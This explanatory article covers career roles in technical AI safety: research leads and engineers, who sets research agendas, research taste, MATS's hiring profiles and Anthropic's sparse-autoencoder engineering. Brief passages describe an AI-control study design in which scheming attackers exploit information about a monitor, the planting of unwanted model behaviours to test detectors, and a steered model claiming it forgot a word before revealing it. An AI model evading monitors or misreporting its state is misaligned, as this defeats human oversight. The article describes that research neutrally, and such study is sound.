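# Research leads and engineers in technical AI safety, and who sets the research goals

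## The two roles and where the distinction comes from

Technical AI safety is research and engineering, as distinct from policy work, meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of the harm would come from people misusing a capable system, and some from misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The field is young and was recently very small. In *AI safety technical research*, a career review from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton estimated that about 300 people worked on the technical side of the gravest risks in 2022, with a range of 76 to 536. Many more have tried to enter the field since. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

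The best-known employers are AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have people working on safety alongside the people who build their products. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI also hire researchers and engineers, and METR specialises in testing whether new systems have dangerous abilities. University groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere do safety research under professors. Governments do safety research too. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, studies the risks of advanced systems and informs policymakers.

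The work ranges from experimental, which most career guides call "empirical," to theoretical. Experimental researchers work directly with current AI models. They design, program and run tests of whether a model is safe and examine the results, or they build deceptive models to study how deception works. All of this takes a lot of programming.

Theoretical researchers reason about systems that nobody has built yet. They ask what properties a safe algorithm should have, then look for an algorithm that has them or a way to check for them. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) further divides this work into mathematical and conceptual research. Mathematical work produces a theorem, a counterexample or a new formal framework. Conceptual work uses mathematics as one tool for telling whether a problem has been solved, and its arguments are rarely watertight. The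 Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, began with the conceptual problem of how to get an advanced AI system to report its beliefs honestly.

Either kind of work requires choosing what to study and carrying out the research. Career guides have long treated these as two jobs.

### The claim about engineers

*AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021), an older 80,000 Hours review, states the division most plainly, sorting technical safety positions into research and engineering. It says that researchers direct the research programme, while engineers create the systems and do the analysis that the programme needs. It adds that engineers "have less influence over the high-level research goals".

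Todd makes that remark as a concession and offers no evidence for it. He argued that engineers should care about safety anyway, for four reasons. Engineers who care will understand what the research is for, and so will prioritise better. They will also be more motivated, and they will shift the culture around them towards safety. Later, they will use the skills and reputation they have built up, which 80,000 Hours calls career capital, on other safety projects.

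The last three reasons are consistent with engineers having no say over goals. The first is harder to reconcile with that, because an engineer can only prioritise better if some decisions about what to do next are the engineer's to make. Todd's phrase "high-level research goals" most naturally refers to a research agenda, the line of questions and methods that a team pursues over many projects. In his review, he doesn't specify who makes which decisions below that level.

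Todd also ranked the two jobs, at least implicitly. He described a path where the eventual aim is to become a research lead who oversees safety research, and he presented engineering as a good alternative for people who don't want to be research scientists.

### Leads and contributors

Rogers-Smith's guide divides the field differently. He adapted his scheme from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who had published his own career advice as Shah (2021), *FAQ*. A research lead is someone whose employer expects them to propose and lead research projects. A research contributor works on a team that carries out projects others proposed; a bibliography's summary of Shah's text calls this role "research helper". Each role can be experimental or theoretical, which gives four job types, and the guide adds two more.

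| Job type | The work | Skills the guide lists |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead, theoretical | Proposes and leads projects that mostly need thinking and writing | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste; strong knowledge of AI alignment |
| Research contributor, theoretical | Rare; in May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of such posts only at ARC | None listed; the guide points to ARC's own hiring post |
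| Research lead, experimental | Proposes and leads projects that achieve or explain something new with current models | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning; moderate programming and machine learning engineering |
| Research contributor, experimental | Carries out, in a team, projects that others proposed | Strong programming; moderate research taste; moderate knowledge of alignment; usually strong machine learning engineering |
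| Professor | Leads an agenda, and also teaches and mentors graduate students | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of AI; moderate technical communication |
| Software engineer | Builds tools for very large models, or reorganises code so that experiments run faster | Strong software engineering, ideally already in hand |

Research taste, which appears in four of the six rows, is the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. MATS, reporting on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, uses the term a little more broadly to include scoping a project sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance.

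In the two experimental rows, leads and contributors need much the same skills, but in different strengths. A lead needs strong research taste and moderate programming ability, while a contributor needs strong programming ability and moderate taste. On this account, a contributor with no taste would be bad at the job.

The distinction rests on what an employer expects of people rather than on their job titles, partly because employers use titles differently. When Rogers-Smith wrote, DeepMind had separate titles for research scientists and research engineers, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a member of technical staff. Job adverts can also mix the two roles. The Center for AI Safety, in its advert for a *Senior Research Engineer*, wants an engineer who will own research projects "from premise to publication", with input from an adviser, which is most of what the guide means by a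 lead. FAR.AI, in its advert for a *Research Lead* (2026), wants someone to set direction and still write code and run experiments.

Rogers-Smith also had a more practical motive. Most research leads have PhDs, so the distinction helps newcomers decide how to train.

Rogers-Smith notes that an engineer at DeepMind could also lead a project after persuading a manager and some collaborators that it was worth doing, but only scientists were expected to. So the distinction between lead and contributor marks who has a duty to come up with projects, not who is allowed to.

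The guide also says that nobody can fully separate the two activities. Leads add value mainly by choosing good projects, and contributors mainly by carrying them out quickly, but leads still need some skill in execution, and contributors still need some skill in choosing how a project should move forward. Suppose a lead proposes to test whether one AI model can catch another writing sabotaged code. The contributor who builds the test has to decide what counts as sabotage in a particular file and work out whether a surprising score is a discovery or a bug. Those choices can easily change what the project finds, even though they don't change the agenda.

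MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) uses a different scheme, based more on what people are like than on what their employers ask of them. It describes three profiles, called Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. A Connector originates new research agendas. An Iterator runs experiments quickly within an existing agenda. An Amplifier manages, communicates, or otherwise helps other people get more done. These profiles only partly overlap with Shah and Rogers-Smith's distinction. A lead who repeatedly proposes projects within someone else's agenda is still a lead, but looks more like an Iterator than a Connector.

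MATS found that another kind of engineer, at the companies that build the most advanced models, turns safety ideas into production systems. These engineers work under many competing constraints. For example, a change that cuts harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or at following instructions. MATS treats this role as distinct from research. People who say that "engineers" have little influence over research goals may mean either these engineers or the ones who build experiments.

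### What 80,000 Hours kept and changed

80,000 Hours first published Hilton's review in June 2023 and updated it the following year. Hilton adopted the split between leads and contributors, but the review does not include Todd's sentence about engineers' influence. Instead, Hilton writes that lead roles are "probably higher-impact in general", but that how much good a person does in any of these jobs depends mostly on how well the job suits them. Hilton also presents contributing as a career to aim for, whereas Todd presented engineering as the alternative for people who would rather not be scientists.

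Influence over the agenda differs from impact. Someone with no say over the agenda can do a great deal of good if it is sound and the experiments are hard to run well, while a lead with full control over a bad agenda may do none. So even if Hilton's ranking is right, it is no evidence for Todd's claim, and an engineer who reads that fit matters more than role learns nothing about who will choose the projects.

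Hilton's definitions still include influence, though. Hilton defines a lead as someone who proposes projects, manages a team and sets direction, and a contributor as someone who concentrates on carrying the research out. Contributors therefore have less influence over goals more or less by definition, but how many engineers are contributors in this sense is an empirical question. Hilton says that many, but not all, contributors in experimental work are engineers, but this doesn't show how many of the people hired as engineers also propose projects and set direction.

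Hilton adds that at some large labs the boundary between contributor and lead is "increasingly blurry". Rogers-Smith had gone further a year earlier, saying that the boundary between research and engineering was dissolving at places like Anthropic and OpenAI. His reasons were that those companies cared less about a PhD as a signal, and that their research relied more on engineering, above all on making models larger, than on finding novel directions. The second reason ties the blurring to a style of research, so a lab that worked differently would have less cause to blur the boundary.

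Hilton and Rogers-Smith are not independent sources. Hilton acknowledges that his review relies largely on Rogers-Smith's guide, and Shah was one of his reviewers. The remark about blurring was already in the version 80,000 Hours first posted, so the 2024 update added no new observation on this point. The guides are a reasonable record of what well-connected people believed in 2022 and 2023, but they are weak evidence of how decisions are made inside a lab.

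### Why theory has few contributors

Both guides describe jobs for theoretical contributors as scarce. Rogers-Smith could name only ARC. A year later, Hilton named ARC as the main nonprofit with such jobs, and also listed some work at Anthropic and a group at Google DeepMind that studies causal incentives. He guessed that most theoretical contributors were in universities, for instance as PhD students working on their professors' projects.

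Part of the explanation is how the field is organised. Rogers-Smith found no established organisations with "shovel-ready" theoretical work, meaning tasks that a newcomer could start on, only academics, independent researchers living on grants, and a couple of small institutes. By contrast, when MATS interviewed people at the big AI companies, it found safety teams with a large backlog of experiments they wanted to run. Such a backlog gives contributors what they need, which is work that someone has already decided is worth doing. Those interviewees were keenest to hire experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background.

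The nature of the work probably explains the rest. An experiment that goes wrong usually gives some sign of it, but theory has poor feedback loops, as Rogers-Smith puts it, and a researcher can spend months on elegant results that do nothing for safety. The main protection is the researcher's own judgement about what matters, so everyone on the project needs a lot of it. Theoretical work is also hard to delegate without handing over decisions. A lead can ask someone to build a test and run it on ten models, but when the work consists of thinking about the problem, choosing which lemma to try next is already a choice of direction. ARC's hiring criteria fit this explanation, because ARC wanted a good deal of research taste even in a role meant for carrying out other people's projects. According to Hilton, it was open to people with no research background, but it looked for creativity, such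 as having original ideas about open problems, and for people who had already thought a lot about alignment.

The dispute over engineers' influence is therefore mostly about experimental work, where an employer can hire one person to choose the questions and another to build the experiments to answer them. Todd's claim is plausible there if it concerns the research agenda. It is much less obvious for the choice of the next project, and even less so for the design of a single experiment, where the person writing the code may be the only one who knows the options. At which of these levels is it true, and for which engineers?

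## What research leads do

Research leads decide which danger to work on, and also smaller matters such as whether to spend another week on an experiment. FAR.AI, founded in 2022 and with a little over 40 staff, described the job in unusual detail in its *Research Lead* advert, posted in April 2026. It wanted people who would "define and own a research workstream end-to-end". It sought new leads in five areas, including persuasion by AI systems and interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings). It also had an open track, "Bring Your Own Agenda", for senior researchers whose plans fitted none of the five.

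In five of the six tracks, FAR.AI has already picked the topic, and the lead decides what to do about it. Applicants needed either a clear research agenda or a strong record plus an area they could turn into an agenda over their first months. The agenda had to include a theory of change, an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. FAR.AI didn't ask for a PhD, but it ruled out newcomers to AI safety.

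### From a worry to an experiment

The lead first has to choose a problem. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, described two ways to do this in an interview published in April 2024. Working top-down, he starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he notices a technique or result that looks promising, pursues it, and works out along the way which problem it might help with. His example of the second was situational awareness, which includes whether a model knows that it is being tested. He thought of a question to ask some models, tried it, and found the answers interesting enough to suggest a way to study the topic, though he hadn't ranked it as the most important in the field.

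A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where the interview appeared, said this would lead to mediocre projects. The commenter argued that researchers who pick whatever is quick and widely discussed will mostly do work that someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied that they disagreed partly about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. If there are more good ideas than people to test them, a fast researcher adds a lot even with unoriginal projects. The backlog of experiments that MATS found at the big AI companies gives Perez some support, although a team can have a long list of experiments that aren't worth running.

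Perez conceded that a purely bottom-up approach would probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor had given them a good direction. He also saw growing reason to work top-down, because researchers had already done many of the easy projects and some safety problems needed solving before companies built more capable models.

Next, the lead has to turn the problem into a question that an experiment can answer. Perez thought many areas of alignment were stuck at this step, with people discussing a topic for a long time and nobody turning it into an experiment.

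Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, give an example of such a translation in AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even when a model is trying to get around them. Researchers test these safeguards with attacks they have designed themselves, but a scheming model might find weaknesses that those attacks miss. That worry is too vague to test, so the example narrows it to whether a model attacks more successfully when it notices things about the system monitoring it, such as how long the system takes to respond. A researcher could build a monitored coding task, give this information to some attackers but not others, and compare how often they succeed. The result would help developers decide whether to hide the information. An AI model wrote this proposal, but the motivating questions behind the study came mostly from proposals by human researchers.

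Those human proposals also show how leads scope a project to a size that people can finish. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote the 93 proposals for fellows in a four-month programme at Anthropic. According to Baig and colleagues, each project had to suit one or two researchers and a compute budget of $15,000 a month. A lead writing for that programme has to choose a part of the agenda that can produce an answer within four months.

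### Which step to do first

Scoping includes deciding the order of the work. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, treats this as a problem in probability in his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. Suppose that a project has two steps and both must succeed. One step takes 1 day and has a 50% chance of success, and the other takes 10 days and has a 90% chance. The researcher learns whether a step has worked only at the end of it, and drops the project if it hasn't. The expected time is then:

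- short, risky step first: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 days
- long, safe step first: 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 days

The project has a 45% chance of success in either order, so the order only changes how much time a failure wastes. Over many such projects, a team would spend about 13 days per success if it began with the risky step, compared with about 24 if it began with the safe one.

On these assumptions, the general rule is to divide each step's chance of failure by its length and start with the step that scores highest. Here the short step scores 0.5 per day and the long one 0.01. Steinhardt also considers a model in which a failure can be discovered at any moment during a step. In that model, if *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length, the failure rate is ln(1/*p*)/*t*, which gives 0.69 per day for the short step and 0.01 for the long one.

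The two models can rank tasks differently in close cases. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes with a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes 4 hours with a 40% chance. The first model ranks the easy task first, while the second ranks the hard one slightly ahead. He thinks both models are somewhat wrong and admits that nobody can estimate the probabilities well in practice. But rough guesses would be enough to get the example with the 1-day and 10-day steps right, because it isn't close.

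Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away the whole plan. Now, when he can't do the risky step first, he looks for a quick way to test it. Before building a large dataset, for instance, he would download a few thousand examples and check whether they were suitable. The estimates needed to order the steps often have to come from whoever will build the thing, so a lead who plans without asking the engineers is likely to get the order wrong.

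### Compute, people and knowing when to stop

A lead also has to secure computing power and people. FAR.AI offers its leads a cluster it manages itself, and discourages applicants who need industry's largest clusters. It also lets leads direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers who extend their agenda. Leads build their own teams, alone or with an engineering co-lead. FAR.AI wants a research direction strong enough to attract other excellent researchers, and tells people who would rather work alone that the role is a poor fit.

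Once there is a team, the lead supervises it. At FAR.AI this includes coaching junior staff in both research and machine learning engineering. The *Research Lead* role advertised by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that informs policymakers about AI risks, also mixes research and engineering. Palisade's lead guides the research direction, writes code, and reviews and refines experiment designs that team members propose. New projects can come from the lead or from an existing backlog. Few people can supervise well, which limits how many juniors an organisation can take on.

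Deciding when to stop a project is hard. FAR.AI warns that its leads' projects may have "unclear markers of progress or success". Perez tries to make the decision early. He runs about a day's worth of experiments, writes up the results and the motivation, and shares the document with colleagues inside and outside Anthropic, whose comments help him decide whether to continue.

Later in a project, the evidence is more ambiguous. Steinhardt notes that a failed experiment usually tests only one of many ways to carry out an idea, so it is weak evidence about the idea itself. He asks why the experiment failed and whether the same cause would make related approaches fail too. He once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, although he could have seen this from his data within a couple of weeks. When he loses enthusiasm for an approach, he tries to show that it can't work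 instead of just dropping it. If he can't show that, he often becomes more optimistic.

Finally, leads try to get their results used. FAR.AI judges its leads by whether they influence what AI companies and governments do, and treats publications as useful but secondary. Leads brief policymakers as well as writing papers. Once a project has solved its core research problem, FAR.AI builds a basic prototype from the result for companies and governments to try. Its staff also test models for companies such as OpenAI before release, which gives leads some access to the people who would need to adopt their work. Judging leads by this influence could distort which problems they choose, since companies more readily adopt solutions to problems they already recognise.

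### Research taste

Some researchers define research taste more broadly than others. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah limits it roughly to choosing good problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI agents have much poorer taste than human research communities, also includes judging what to read and which methods to try. Other researchers use the term for every open-ended decision in a project, such as which odd result to chase. An engineer who runs experiments but never picks problems has little use for taste on Olah's definition, but uses it every day on the broadest one.

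Most researchers believe that people learn taste through practice and feedback, and that this takes a long time because the feedback is slow. A researcher may find out the same day that an experiment was badly designed, but may not find out for months or years that the problem was a bad choice. People therefore tend to get good at small decisions first. A mentor can shorten the process. In one common exercise, the researcher predicts the mentor's advice before asking for it and, if the prediction was wrong, works out why.

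The 2024 MATS report on talent needs, by yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a pseudonym), describes two routes to developing taste. Iterators, the fast experimenters, run many experiments while following the field's debates. Connectors, who originate agendas, depend more on regular argument with people who know the field, partly because experiments can't yet test many of their ideas about future systems. All of this is practitioners' advice and impressions, and none of it measures whether the methods work.

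Two studies have measured how well experienced people judge research ideas, and in neither did they do very well. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing to judge 45 pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a model to break its safety rules. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Using only the best judge on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the figure to 60%. Individual judges agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a shared sense of quality.

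The test was harsh, since it used only 45 pairs from a difficult subset and the judges spent about nine minutes on each. Every idea had also been good enough for someone to try and report. Experts may be much better at weeding out hopeless ideas, or at picking problems that matter, which is what Olah means by taste.

Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, to score AI-written proposals for safety research and then discuss their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, their preferences matched 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was clearly above chance only where a researcher reported strong confidence, reaching 68% in those cases. The most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was differing expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% of cases the researchers weighted importance,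 tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% somebody had misread the proposal.

This study measured agreement, so it can't show who was right. But if experienced researchers differ this much about which of two projects is better, a lead's choice between reasonable projects is partly a bet. An engineer who disagrees may well be right, and a day of small experiments may do more to resolve the disagreement than either person's taste.

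### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS based its three profiles, and its account of which ones employers want, on two rounds of interviews. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting from 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. The resulting report presents what its authors took to be the consensus, with no count of how many people held each view. MATS held the other 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work. It chose the organisations using its own understanding of the field, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any fine ranking.

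In 2024, the ranking depended on the type of employer:

| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the big AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors |

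University groups also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did. In a comment on the report, yams said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

Demand for Connectors was low because most small organisations had formed around one Connector's vision and needed people to carry it out. Funders also preferred proposals within a few established directions to many new agendas. When asked about hiring another person with big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people offered ideas that weren't.

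Another commenter pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like "asking a company how many CEOs they want". An organisation with a founder's agenda has little reason to hire someone with a rival one, even if the field might gain from a new organisation. In reply, yams said that the report had deliberately avoided saying much about what new organisations would need. So the 2024 interviews are decent evidence about job openings but poor evidence about how much good another Connector would do.

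In late 2025, technical employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the daily work of running experiments. MATS also said that training people who can set agendas may help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones. These are forecasts, and interviewees' predictions about future needs in 2024 had shown no consistent pattern. When a reader asked how the first report had held up, the second report's author said MATS hadn't formally checked. His impression was that the profiles were still sound, but that companies now wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste".

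Some of the field's best-known research leads are Iterators, and so are many of the engineers they hire. The 2024 report gives Perez as its central example of an Iterator, along with Olah and Neel Nanda, who were both leading interpretability teams at the time. In the comments, yams also called research engineering a largely Iterator role. The two jobs can overlap, as at FAR.AI, which hires senior research engineers to lead projects within its existing workstreams. Most Connectors can also design and run experiments, and yams and colleagues expected that experienced Iterators would often do well in roles meant for Connectors.

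### Research managers

An Amplifier may manage a research team without choosing what it studies. At FAR.AI, the *Head of Engineering (Research)* manages the leads of the research teams and holds them accountable for progress, spending about 90% of the time on management. FAR.AI tells applicants who want to lead a research direction that the job is a poor fit. The head of engineering is still senior to research leads, and the advertised pay is higher, at $200,000 to $350,000 a year compared with $170,000 to $270,000.

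In 2024, several growing organisations told MATS that they were looking for an Amplifier who also had strong taste and vision, but found that people with those qualities tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to hire for the ability to work with others, since their existing leaders could supply the direction. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that managers were the team's most important hiring priority, because a shortage was likely to limit its growth. By yams's estimate, one manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators.

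Fellowships divide the work in much the same way. *About my Job* is a first-hand account by a research manager at MATS in London in 2025, who had spent ten years in technology jobs in finance. He met each fellow for about half an hour a week to review progress, set goals and prepare for meetings with the mentor, who provided most of the research supervision. He found that he could often help without a deep technical understanding of the project. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, similarly advises that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. Such managers are hard to find, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves.

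Managers still affect what gets studied. The London manager made a point of challenging fellows' plans because he thought too much support and too little criticism early on could lead someone into uninformative experiments. MATS's *Research Manager* advert lists feedback on research directions among the duties. Another managerial job at MATS, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, comes even closer to setting direction. The person in that job recruits mentors and proposes, three or four times a year, how to divide the fellows among mentors and their agendas. In the advert, MATS asks for "real taste about AI safety research".

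## What engineers do, and how tools shape the questions

When a research lead chooses an experiment that nobody has the software to run, engineers in technical AI safety write that software and often run the experiment too. They do several kinds of engineering, and one person may do more than one kind in a week.

Some engineers train models or fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They might do this to remove an unwanted behavior, or to plant one so that colleagues can check whether their tests detect it. Running experiments at scale is a separate skill that involves splitting the work across many GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and handling failures. Other engineers write evaluation software, which gives a model test tasks and scores the results.

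Interpretability research needs tools for looking inside models. The sample projects in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advert include Garcon, which lets researchers access a large model's internals from an ordinary coding notebook, and a data pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of numbers from inside a model.

Engineers also put safeguards into products. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people, asks in its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* advert for someone to build monitoring that detects misuse and to ship changes to the company's models and products based on the team's findings. This person also leads design discussions about whether the infrastructure can support "future research directions", and so has to guess what researchers will want to ask next.

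### Why the handover stopped working

Before Rogers-Smith said that the boundary between research and engineering was dissolving, Andy Jones had explained why this might happen in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote it to persuade good programmers to apply to safety organisations, which he said were short of engineers.

Jones's argument starts with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It did surprisingly well at a broad range of tasks, and Jones thought it plausible that some of the problems people feared in future systems were already present in it. Safety researchers could therefore run experiments instead of only making predictions. But experiments on a real AI system need a lot of custom software. Jones estimated that these projects involved hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code.

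He contrasted this with an older way of organising research, where researchers write rough prototypes and hand them to engineers to clean up. That only works if the prototype is easy to write. If even a first result requires a serious piece of software, there is no rough version to hand over, and whoever builds the software is involved in the research from the start. Jones thought the older picture led engineers to apply for research jobs instead of engineering ones, and that employers then judged them on things they were worse at.

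Jones offered four anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, which plot how a model improves during training, and trying variations on the model's architecture. One of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other. The new hire who had most excited his colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

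The anecdote about the engineers with the learning curves is probably the best evidence of the four, because choosing which architecture to try next is a research decision. The one about the researcher with the protocol shows only that researchers had to do engineering too, and the one about the cluster-builder shows what Anthropic valued in a recruit. None of the anecdotes is evidence about who chose the company's research agenda. Jones was also recruiting, so he had a reason to make engineering jobs sound like research.

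*The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), by Anthropic's interpretability team, gives a similar account. The team's early papers had needed relatively little engineering but its newer ones needed a lot, and staff often switched between research and engineering. This was also a recruitment post, and the team of 18 wanted at least five more senior engineers. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides more independent support. It describes a large release of interpretability tools, and the person who led the project and the writing also programmed the visualisations and some of the evaluations.

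But the 2024 post also weakens part of Jones's argument. He had said that experimenting was now an engineering problem "from the get-go". The interpretability team's first training data fitted on a single GPU, and the team doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure for an idea until it has had some success, because many ideas fail. So prototypes can still be built with little engineering. Jones's argument fits the next stage better, when someone has to test whether a result from a tiny model holds in a large one.

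Ready-made tools further weaken the division between researchers and engineers. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship led the work on the company's open-source library for tracing the steps a model takes towards an answer. Anyone can use the library on a prompt of their choice through a website, which lets a researcher skip most of the engineering. There is still a handover, but instead of researchers passing work to engineers, engineers pass a finished tool to researchers they may never have met.

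### Finding features in a large model

Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders shows how engineering choices affect which questions researchers can ask. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each one stands for a single concept.

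For activations *x*, the strength of feature *i* is *f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant *b*:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Training looks for the values that minimise this quantity, averaged over the data:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

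The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the use of features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

In October 2023, the team showed that this worked on a one-layer model. Nobody knew whether it would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

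They first had to decide where in the model to look, and chose a single point halfway through, in the stream of activations that passes between layers. They expected to find abstract concepts there. The stream is also smaller than the layers of neurons it runs between, so training on it took less compute, which made the project affordable. But the autoencoders could then show only which concepts were present at the midpoint, not how the model had arrived at them.

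Engineers have to shuffle the activations used to train an autoencoder, because otherwise it learns false patterns from their order. By the time of the one-layer work, the team already had 100 terabytes to shuffle, or 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each. Its first method for data too big for memory divided the output among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and kept only its own share. This was quick to write, but as the data grew, the time for a shuffle went from hours to days.

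In the replacement, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and deals it out into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the data for the first hundredth of the final order, the second files hold the next hundredth, and so on. This splits the full shuffle into 100 shuffles, each 100 times smaller, and if those are still too big, the engineers run another pass. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can handle 10 terabytes and three can handle a petabyte, so 100 terabytes needs three. Those three passes read about 300 terabytes in total, while the old method, with the same memory per job, would have needed 1,000 jobs that each read all 100 terabytes, or 100 petabytes in total.

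A team that waits days for a shuffle will try fewer experiments, so this work mattered even though none of it was new computer science. Anthropic says the team got the idea from a blog post.

With the data ready, the team trained autoencoders of three sizes. One engineer wrote code to split a single autoencoder across several chips, which the larger ones required. The compute needed grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so the team ran many smaller trials to find the best balance between the two and used the trend to plan the largest run. Many features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

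| Features in the autoencoder | Share dead | Features still in use (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest autoencoder had eight times as many features as the middle one but used only about four times as many. Anthropic didn't publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of its plots, so outsiders can't easily work out what the training cost.

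The team planned around the quantity that training minimises, a convenient measure that they admitted was only a stand-in for what they wanted, features that people can understand. Such measures may mislead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that standard scores for sparse autoencoders often fail to tell a trained model from one with random parameters. A team that picks its autoencoders by a score like that can work efficiently towards the wrong goal.

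A trained autoencoder is a set of numbered directions with no labels. To learn what feature 31,164,353 stands for, somebody has to see the text that activates it. The team built a pipeline that searches 100 million tokens for such text. For each of millions of features, it keeps the strongest examples and a random selection of weaker ones. That feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pipeline started as a single job, which the team soon outgrew. The hard part was that the examples for any one feature were scattered across the whole dataset, so the engineers added a pass that first sorts the activations by group of features, which lets later jobs read only what they need.

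Even then, the team knew only that a feature tended to be active around certain text. To find out whether it affected the model's behaviour, they had to change it while the model was running. Jones, a co-author of the paper, extended the software so that researchers could record activations and inject altered ones. When they turned up a feature for insecure code to five times its highest observed level, the model wrote a program with a classic memory bug. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, but when they turned up a feature for internal conflict, it gave the word and said it couldn't forget things.

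Researchers still could not answer some questions. Templeton and colleagues thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude.

The tools also influenced which findings the team showed. The team picked features with straightforward meanings for its first detailed examples, partly because the automated scoring was more reliable on them. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique from the same month, complained of "streetlight demos", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. It accepted that the work was useful science but said the work hadn't shown that autoencoders help find and fix a model's faults. Templeton and colleagues largely agreed, writing that they hadn't shown any feature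 to be useful for safety.

### From features to steps, and the problem of attention

The next question was how features combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) answered part of it with a different network, the cross-layer transcoder. This network imitates the computation that a model's neurons do, whereas an autoencoder only describes the result. Each of the transcoder's features can contribute to every later layer, and researchers can then draw a graph of which features led to which. For instance, when a small 18-layer research model completed an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", they could follow separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, "DAG".

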